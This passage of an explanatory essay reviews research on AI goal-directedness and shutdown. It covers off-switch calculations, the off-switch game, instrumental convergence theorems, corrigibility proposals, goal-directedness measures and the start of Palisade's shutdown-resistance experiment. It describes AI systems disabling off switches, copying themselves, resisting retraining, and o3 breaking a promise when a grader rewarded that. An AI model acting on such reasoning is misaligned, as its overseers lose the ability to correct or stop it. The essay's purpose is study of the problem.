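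Developers might also give an AI a desire for the outcome that doesn't make a treacherous turn look attractive in new situations. In a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak and acts against people once it is strong enough to succeed. Byrnes refers to process-based supervision, in which people judge an AI's steps and not just its final results. A commenter on the same post described a version in which the AI works toward an objective six months away, and a person rates each hour of its work by how sensible it looks as a way of getting there. Blocking the supervisor might help with the objective, but a supervisor is unlikely to give it a good rating. But the supervisor may also reject good steps whose purpose isn't apparent, so the AI could perform worse than one trained on results alone. Byrnes thinks the idea is sound in principle and is sceptical about making it work in practice.

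Finally, people could choose not to build AI that pursues distant outcomes by itself. They could keep humans involved in each decision, or build systems that only answer questions. Byrnes acknowledges that there is economic pressure to build the more autonomous kind, which he illustrates with an imagined investor.

### How long the tasks are now

If Soares is right, models that can complete longer tasks should be more persistent, which researchers can check. A model that could run a project for weeks but gave up or changed its aim at each new obstacle would be evidence against his argument. If Christiano is right, persistence will depend more on how widely developers have trained a model with rewards. The two views are hard to tell apart at present because reinforcement learning is also a large part of how developers have made models better at long tasks. Testing the persistence of a model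 that could finish very long tasks with little of this training would help show which view is right.

The usual measure of task length comes from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates the difficulty of each by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it completes about half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for several well-known models:

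| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling in a little under five months on average. By May 2026 it had reached about 16 hours with Claude Mythos Preview.

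The recent numbers are rough. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best models had almost exhausted METR's supply of hard tasks, and gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Marcus (2026) points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the 16-hour figure applies only to software and allows the model to fail half the time. If a model were equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, a 16-hour horizon at 50 per cent success would shrink to about 5 hours at 80 per cent.

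In November 2026, METR published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did less well when the work required judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

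Figures from inside AI companies are lower. OpenAI reported the same month, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on research tasks given to its agents in October that would take a person two to four hours. The agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of them without help. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses company data like these to argue that real work is much messier than METR's tasks, and that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what models can do.

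This gap matters for Soares's argument, which is about messy work. Lee notes that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, so a model can finish a long one without meeting many surprises. A 16-hour horizon on such tasks is weak evidence that a model can handle 16 hours of unforeseen obstacles. If Soares is right, persistence should track performance on real work more closely than performance on METR's tasks. Performance on real work is lower but rising quickly. OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March and twice that share in October.

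## When the designers become the obstacle

A system that gets around blocked roads and missing files won't necessarily resist its operators. To resist an intervention, it must represent the intervention and have an output that can affect it, as with any obstacle. It must also expect to do worse if the operator intervenes, and give the operator's wishes too little weight to make up for that loss.

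A chess engine can't keep itself running, but an agent with internet access might be able to. Thornley (2024) points out in *The shutdown problem* that such an agent could disable its off switch, make promises or threats, or copy itself to other servers.

*Human Control* (2023) describes shutdown as a causal chain. The system does something, a human responds with an instruction, the system obeys or disobeys, and it either shuts down or keeps running. A system can therefore interfere before anyone gives an instruction, for example by hiding a fault so nobody sees a reason to stop it. Even if the system obeys, it counts as shut down only if any other agents it has started have stopped too.

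### When disabling the switch pays

Suppose a system will reach its goal with probability 0.9 if it keeps running and has no chance if its operator switches it off, which the operator will do with probability 0.3. If reaching the goal is worth 1, leaving the off switch alone is worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Disabling the switch is worth 0.9 minus a penalty for the time and effort it takes. With a penalty of 0.01, disabling it is worth 0.89, so a system that compares only these numbers will disable the switch. It would leave the switch alone if the penalty were more than 0.27.

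The calculation contains no fear of death and no value placed on survival. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

The calculation can also include respect for the operator, as a penalty for defying them. If the penalty is 0.3, the system leaves the switch alone. But the penalty has to grow with the value of the goal. If the goal is worth 10 instead of 1, the system loses 2.7 on average by being stopped, and a penalty of 0.3 is too small to keep it from interfering with the switch.

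### The off-switch game

In this calculation, an operator who might switch the machine off is no different from a power supply that might fail. But people usually have a reason for stopping a machine, and a machine built to help them could treat that reason as information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act without asking, propose the action and let a human decide whether to switch it off, or switch itself off. Its only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

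Suppose a robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −15 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth 6 − 6 = 0 on average, the same as switching itself off. If the human knows what the action is worth and will stop it only if it is bad, proposing it is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot does better with a working off switch because the human knows something it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, such a robot never gains by disabling the switch, and it does strictly better by deferring whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

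The benefit shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and it shrinks further if the human makes mistakes. In the table, the payoffs stay the same while the robot's confidence that the action is good varies. The last column is for a human who is equally likely to misjudge a good action and a bad one.

| Robot's confidence | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
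|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 6 | 50% |
| 90% | 7.5 | 9 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.9 | 1.5% |

At 99 per cent confidence, the robot overrides anyone who makes more than about one mistake in 67 decisions. Sometimes this is the right choice, as when a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. In that example, from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident robot would also override a competent engineer.

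They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C),

where π′ is how quickly the human's probability of allowing the action rises with its true value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The gain grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices follow the action's real value. The subtracted part is what the robot would expect to lose if people overruled it at random, as lightning might.

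Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want isn't much use to them. Extra uncertainty also reduces the robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose among. Another difficulty is that the human is the robot's only source of information in this game. A robot that could learn about human preferences elsewhere might disable the switch, look up the answer and then decide for itself.

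*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that, when the human has limited rationality, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty helps only because the robot already aims at what is good for the human. A system with some other goal would use the operator's opinion of its plans only as a warning that someone is about to stop it.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

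Many goals would give a system a reason to avoid being stopped. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The drives he described include protecting themselves from harm, protecting their goals from modification and acquiring resources.

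Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He thought the word "drive" was misleading, since most people file tax returns to serve their other goals without feeling a drive to do it. He also argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, we can't count on a system to start caring about its operator's wishes just because it has become more intelligent.

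Bostrom considers keeping one's goals even more fundamental than survival, particularly for software that can copy itself. The earlier calculation shows why. Suppose that after stopping the system, the operator starts a replacement with the same goal and a 0.8 chance of reaching it. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87, so tampering is worthwhile only if its downside is less than 0.03. If the replacement has a different goal, the threshold goes back up to 0.27. A system might therefore readily accept an upgrade but still resist retraining.

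### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and follows an optimal policy, meaning no other policy would collect more reward. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave.

For example, imagine an agent that has to settle permanently in one of four states, either shutdown or one of three rooms. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward therefore avoids shutdown in the other 18. With 99 rooms, it would avoid shutdown in 99 per cent of the arrangements.

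The theorems extend this to much more complicated environments. Roughly, if one choice leaves the agent with a copy of every option that another choice offers, plus some more, the choice with more options is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if you shuffle which states get which rewards in any reward function, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man. If the rules stay the same but the scoring changes, most ways of scoring still make it optimal not to die immediately.

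"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

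The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal. They only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also point out that designers try to choose good reward functions, so the shuffled versions aren't all equally likely in practice. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the result to a wide range of decision procedures that aren't optimal, but it doesn't establish which reward functions or goals real training produces.

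### Thornley's theorem

Thornley starts from an agent's preferences and doesn't count reward functions. His agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. In the basic version, tampering is free and changes only the probability of a press. He assumes that:

- the agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available
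- it predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account now
- it doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens otherwise
- moving probability between outcomes that it considers equally good makes no difference to it
- if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C
- it prefers a higher chance of the outcome it prefers.

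An agent that prefers the button pressed or unpressed will therefore reliably try to cause or prevent a press, depending on its preference.

This result does not apply to an agent with no preference either way, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely lack a preference. He imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it has no preference between three facts in a short run and two in a long one. Since it prefers three facts in a long run to two, it must also prefer three in a long run to three in a short one. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. This theorem also assumes that the agent can compare any two prospects, either preferring one or ranking them as equal.

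Thornley's third theorem drops the assumption that tampering requires no sacrifice. An agent with even minimal patience will sometimes give up progress now to control the button later, and a more patient agent will give up more. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on the governance of AI agents, cites this work and identifies a condition Thornley leaves open, that tampering always requires a greater sacrifice than the agent would make. Operators might be able to meet that condition with better security, at least until the system learns to defeat it.

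### Objections from Gallow and Thorstad

Bostrom infers what an agent will probably pursue from what would be useful to it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow rejects that inference. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values his time more than the money.

Gallow then tests the thesis on Sia, an imaginary superintelligence whose desires we draw at random from all possible desires. In any one-off decision, she is equally likely to prefer either of two given acts. But Gallow finds that she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve her desires and give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources, and notes that ending the life of a novel and disruptive agent might leave less to chance than protecting it. He concludes that the biases he does find support Bostrom's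 prediction of catastrophe only weakly, at best.

One reply is that Sia could be indifferent on average between any two plans and still be very likely to choose a certain kind of plan. If one plan begins with shutdown and a thousand begin with staying on, and each is equally likely to be her favourite, she will almost certainly stay on. This fits Gallow's own finding about later choices, and it is close to what Turner and colleagues proved. Gallow has himself identified his way of assigning probabilities to desires as the place to object. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that agents will tend to pursue power, but thinks it may not help us predict much, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they offer.

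The philosopher David Thorstad raises a related objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI could likewise have many goals, including respect for people. To get from instrumental convergence to catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems would pursue power so strongly that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying all their competitors.

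Having several goals helps only if respect for people carries enough weight. Thorstad is optimistic about this because language models understand morality well. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly, and it refused for the right reasons. But a model can identify what is right without giving it much weight when it acts. In the o3 experiment, the late version of the model usually broke an explicit promise when its information indicated that the grader rewarded doing so. Thorstad's example is better evidence against the old fear that an AI would take its instructions too literally.

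His objection to the theorems of Turner and colleagues is more convincing. He asks us to replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, most reward functions favour entering it. Either we can remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland much like shutdown, in which case the number of states doesn't determine what it does. He adds that he could commit many crimes against an old lady crossing the road, but the number of options doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

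This is a good reason not to read the theorems as forecasts about trained systems, but the simpler calculation still holds. An agent trying to build a factory won't get it built by counting sheep or by shutting down, so it has a reason to avoid a switch that would make it do either.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, distinguishes resisting shutdown in general from resisting it when continuing to operate would cause a catastrophe. Only the second supports the argument for existential risk, and a catastrophe would set back most goals. He considers existing shutdown experiments too limited to show that systems would resist in that case. One difficulty is that neither the system nor its operator may know in time whether continuing would cause a catastrophe. Operators need the switch to work even when they have only a vague suspicion, and a system that is confident in its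 plan may think they are wrong.

Thorstad then disputes Thornley's assumption that the agent doesn't care about tampering as such. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks but drops them when told to. An AI might similarly prefer to keep running, yet prefer to stop if someone asks. The request is also evidence that something may be about to go badly wrong, as in the off-switch game. Thorstad grants that this fails if the agent doesn't care about human preferences, but says that people who expect it not to care have to argue for that.

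Thornley's partial answer is that AI systems' behavior is so hard to explain or predict that he doubts anyone could currently be confident of having trained in an aversion to tampering that is both general and strong enough. Thorstad replies that a system can fall well short of doing everything we want and still be unwilling to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Much of their disagreement is therefore about the burden of proof. The theorems show that a competent agent needs something to keep it from tampering, but not how often ordinary training will supply it.

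### Corrigibility

Corrigibility research aims to keep the persistence that makes a system useful against accidents and opponents, while removing the persistence that works against its operator. Thorstad lists four conditions that Soares and colleagues set for corrigibility in 2015. A corrigible system tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes.

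One approach is to compensate the system for being stopped. In the example with the 0.9 chance of success, the designers could credit the system with 0.9 whenever the operator stops it. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.63 + 0.27 = 0.9, more than the 0.89 from tampering. The credit has to be the right size, because a credit of 1 would make the system try to get itself stopped. Even with the right credit, the system gains nothing from having a working switch. If the switch broke and repairing it would lower the system's expected score by 0.01, the system would leave it broken, which violates the repair condition.

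Designers could instead give the operator's instruction absolute priority. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, require that blocking a shutdown instruction always be worse than complying with it. Non-Archimedean utilities are values that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh. A rule like this would keep scruples from giving way when the stakes rise, but it would also make it extremely important who can issue the instruction, as the example of the toddler in the self-driving car shows.

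Thornley has explored dropping the assumption that an agent can compare any two prospects. The agent would have preferences only between runs of the same length, so it would try to do well however long a run lasted, without preferring longer or shorter runs. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in simple grid games where pressing a button changed the game's length. The agents learned to choose almost randomly between short and long games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they got.

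Thorstad objects that this reduces performance too much. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100, an agent that picks between them at random collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Part of that loss is intended, since the operator is supposed to decide how long the system runs. But an agent with no preference about how long it runs has no more reason to avoid a crash than to avoid being switched off, and most customers would want it to avoid the crash.

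## How goal-directedness and persistence are measured

A theorem about tampering with an off switch applies to a real system only if the system has goals in the relevant sense. Researchers can't read goals directly from a neural network's weights, so they have to infer them from the system's behaviour or from patterns in its internal activity. Most of the behavioural methods go back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the idea that we can treat a system as having goals whenever doing so helps us predict its behaviour. In principle, someone could predict Stockfish's next move by tracing its code step by step, but it is far easier to assume that the program is trying to win. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that, on this view, two different accounts of a system's goal can both be valid if both predict its behaviour well.

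A system's behaviour can match a goal by luck, so predicting it accurately from that goal doesn't show that the system is pursuing it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Anyone who assumed that the rock was trying to stop the water would predict its behaviour perfectly. But the rock wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, whereas a company that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper therefore defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects.

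They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slides the opposite way three times in four, these probabilities swap. Once it has learned about the change, a mouse that is after cheese will start heading left, even though the cheese is still usually on the right, while a mouse that just likes going right will keep heading right.

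Under this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. A trained policy usually won't adapt to such a change, but the training process would have produced a different policy if the change had been present during training. Language models are harder to classify, since a model can respond to a change described in its input without retraining.

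### Putting a number on it

Kenton's definition only sorts systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The researcher first proposes a goal, written as a utility function U that gives each outcome a value. The next step is to imagine a range of agents that pursue this goal with different levels of competence. Each behaves as randomly as it can while still achieving its level of utility, so that the comparison assumes nothing about it except the goal and the competence. The score is how much better the best-fitting imaginary agent predicts the real system than random guessing does:

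MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log π̂(D | Pa) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the real system's policy, and the maximum is taken over the imaginary agents π̂. The sum runs over the system's decisions D, each with n options, and Pa is the information available at each decision. E is the average over what the real system does. For a single decision, an imaginary agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β is its competence. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with infinite β always chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

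Suppose a mouse chooses between a path with cheese, worth +1, and an empty path, worth −1, and takes the cheese path 90 per cent of the time. The best-fitting imaginary agent does the same, which requires β = ln 3, or about 1.1. The score is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.37 nats. A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.

| How often the mouse takes the cheese path | Score in nats |
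|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A mouse that takes the cheese path only 10 per cent of the time also scores 0.37, because it avoids cheese as reliably as the other mouse seeks it.

The score measures how strong the evidence is that the system is steering towards the goal rather than acting at random. Evidence adds up over decisions, so ten perfect choices of this kind score 6.9 nats, and scores from tasks of different sizes aren't directly comparable. Reaching an easy goal provides less evidence. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies in a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. When they enlarged the target area from one square to four, the best policy's score for reaching it fell, because more of the possible policies would have done well.

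The score also depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any system that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. A system could also get a low score while strongly pursuing an outcome the researcher didn't consider.

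A high score doesn't show persistence, because the calculation covers only the situations the system encounters. The robot that shoots at anything blue could score as high as a true minimiser of blue while its laser worked. The video game policy that ran to the end of the level would have scored well for the goal of collecting the coin while the coin was at the end. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that changing the situation might help distinguish true goals from ones that only happen to fit the behaviour.

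### Closing the usual route

Measuring persistence requires an obstacle. The experimenter chooses an outcome in advance and counts how often the system reaches it under normal conditions, then closes the usual route, leaves a detour open, and counts again. A system might fail the second time because it can't use the detour, so the experimenter also needs a third set of runs in which the instructions describe the detour.

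The following numbers are invented. Two programs each try to deliver a file to a server 100 times under each condition. One is a fixed script, and the other makes a new plan when a step fails.

| Deliveries out of 100 (invented) | Fixed script | Replanning system |
|---|---|---|
| Usual route open | 98 | 90 |
| Usual route closed, detour open | 3 | 81 |
| Usual route closed, detour written into the instructions | 97 | 88 |

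With the usual route open, the script looks slightly more goal-directed than the replanning system. After the closure, the script succeeds only 3 per cent as often as before, while the replanning system succeeds 90 per cent as often. The third row shows that the script could have used the detour if someone had written it in. The replanning system's drop from 90 to 81 could be chance, because with 100 runs per condition the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 19.

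A test that blocks a system's route to its goal should use a block the system didn't meet in training, because otherwise a success may only show a habit. The experimenter should also vary who or what blocks the route. If the task is to deliver a file, the server could crash, a competitor could lock the file, or the operator could withdraw permission to send it, with the same detour open each time. A corrigible system would deliver the file about as often as before after a crash, but almost never after the operator withdrew permission. Shutdown tests are an extreme case, in which the operator tries to stop the whole system. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes tests based on intervention, to separate systems that merely appear to have goals from those with a mechanism that stores and stabilises goals.

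### Does the goal depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard's case against objective measurement begins with technical objections. If there is no cheese in the maze, every strategy for finding cheese is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random is behaving optimally. The same is true of a stone, which can't move, and of a mouse beside a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero on their measure for any goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available in the empty maze, so the result doesn't separate a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that isn't. They accept that problems of this kind are easy to fix.

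Their conceptual objections are harder to answer. The mouse's goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in cheese or an end to hunger, and all of these predict the same path through the maze. It isn't clear whether legally owning some cheese would satisfy a goal of "obtaining cheese". If there are two mice and one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the other may be reasoning about it in turn. Methods for solving such games exist, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

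Looking inside a system may not reveal its goals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. This is weak evidence about large models, since the networks were tiny and the tasks artificial. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that the classifier may be at fault.

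They recommend studying goal-directed behaviour in realistic simulations with several agents, where researchers can watch it develop without first deciding what the goal is. They want researchers to use existing measures only where the modelling assumptions hold, and to state those assumptions prominently. They admit that simulations can go out of date as people find new uses for AI.

Rajcic and Søgaard's argument succeeds against the idea that a score can reveal a system's one true goal. It is weaker against the closed-route test, which only requires two observers to agree on whether an outcome has happened. The observers could disagree about whether the replanning system "wants" to deliver the file and still both count 81 deliveries. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves list persistence among the things simulations could examine. However, the observer still has to choose the outcome and the obstacle,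 and a system that persists towards one outcome may readily give up on another.

### Separating effort from ability

A weak system and an uncommitted one can fail in the same way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate them by measuring how much of its ability a model uses on a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

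Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model builds a tower 16.5 cm high. Choosing blocks at random would give 15 cm, and full use of the model's measuring skill would give 17 cm. The model gained 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over random choice, so it scores 0.75. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but a typical reading was off by 10 per cent of the block's height, so a careful builder would average several. They also asked each model just to estimate the height of a single block, to find out how well it could measure. They then simulated the towers the model would have built if it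 had measured that well in the tower task.

No model fully used its ability in this task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but its results still fell well short of its ability.

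Some of the tasks also involved obstacles. In one, the software replaced 20 per cent of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The two leading models still performed about as well as their abilities predicted. In another, a tower of 15 blocks collapsed when it reached a set height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, models that scored higher on the main tasks also tended to rebuild more, which supports the view that goal-directedness is a fairly general trait. But the model could rebuild by repeating what it had just done, so the task tests willingness to try again more than the ability to find another way.

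The newest of these models date from early 2025, so the individual scores are out of date. The method also covers only the goal stated in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal it learned in training, such as keeping its answers short.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with public weights, to reach a goal on fully visible grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. On average, 97 per cent of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

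In tests by Arghal and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B fetched the key and reached the goal in every run where a locked door blocked the way. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards it. They suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys matter in games. Its behaviour resembles that of the policy that collected more keys than it could use, although GPT-OSS-20B still reached the goal 98.9 per cent of the time. The locked-door runs show that the model can complete a necessary extra step, but they don't test persistence, because the door was visible from the start. To test that, the door would have to close after the model had set off.

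Arghal and colleagues also trained a classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal close to their real positions. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so many mistakes may have come from an inaccurate internal picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, two of the four directions are often equally good, so even a random move would often be right on the reconstructed grid. And when the researchers altered the internal activity that the classifier read, the model's behaviour didn't reliably change.

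This result only partly weakens the pessimistic conclusion that Rajcic and Søgaard drew from their failed classifier. Arghal and colleagues found where the model represents the goal to be, but a prompt had already told the model what the goal was. Finding a goal that nobody had named would be much harder.

### The same mistake or a different one

If a system is pursuing a wrong goal, its failures should have something in common. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) contrasted an AI that narrowly pursues the wrong goal with one that pursues no consistent goal, and described humans as a "hot mess" of the second kind. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, turned the contrast into a measurement. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

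error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and one whose errors cancel out on average scores 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. When the models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their error. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was more incoherent, though about as accurate. A long argument may be able to justify more of the possible answers, in which case the pattern partly reflects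 the questions rather than the models.

Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected, but an agent acting in the world usually can't undo its actions and try again. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for goals that developers have mistakenly rewarded, which they think deserve more attention as a result.

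*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, objects that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model that almost never fails could get a very high score and still be dangerous. In reply, a member of the research team agreed that the term had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for overstatements in the accompanying blog post but defended the paper, calling the effect of model size complex and the effect of task length extremely robust. He added that a deceptive AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people didn't want.

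That last point holds only if the AI deceives people most of the time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives the right answer in 90 per cent of runs and the same wrong answer in the other 10 per cent. Under the Brier score, one of the error measures in the paper, the average error is 0.2, of which 0.02 is squared bias and 0.18 is variance. Error-incoherence is 90 per cent, even though every mistake is the same. A model that pursued one particular wrong goal in a tenth of its runs would look like a hot mess. This doesn't explain the finding about long tasks, because the models made more errors on those, and in this simple case more errors would lower error-incoherence.

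The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no serious flaws in what they rewarded, so the experiments gave models little opportunity to pursue a wrongly rewarded goal. No one obstructed the models either, so the results don't show how persistently a model would pursue such a goal. On a safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set. It shows that a single answer can reveal little about what a model would do if someone really tried to disconnect it.

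## What experiments and incidents show about present systems

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) started to shut down thirteen language models while they were working on tasks, to test whether the models would resist. They ran more than 100,000 trials. Their organisation, Palisade Research, studies the risks of advanced AI.

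Each model worked on a simulated computer and solved a short series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it received a message that requesting the next problem would shut the machine down. A model counted as complying if it made the request anyway and left its task unfinished, and as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and went on to answer more problems.

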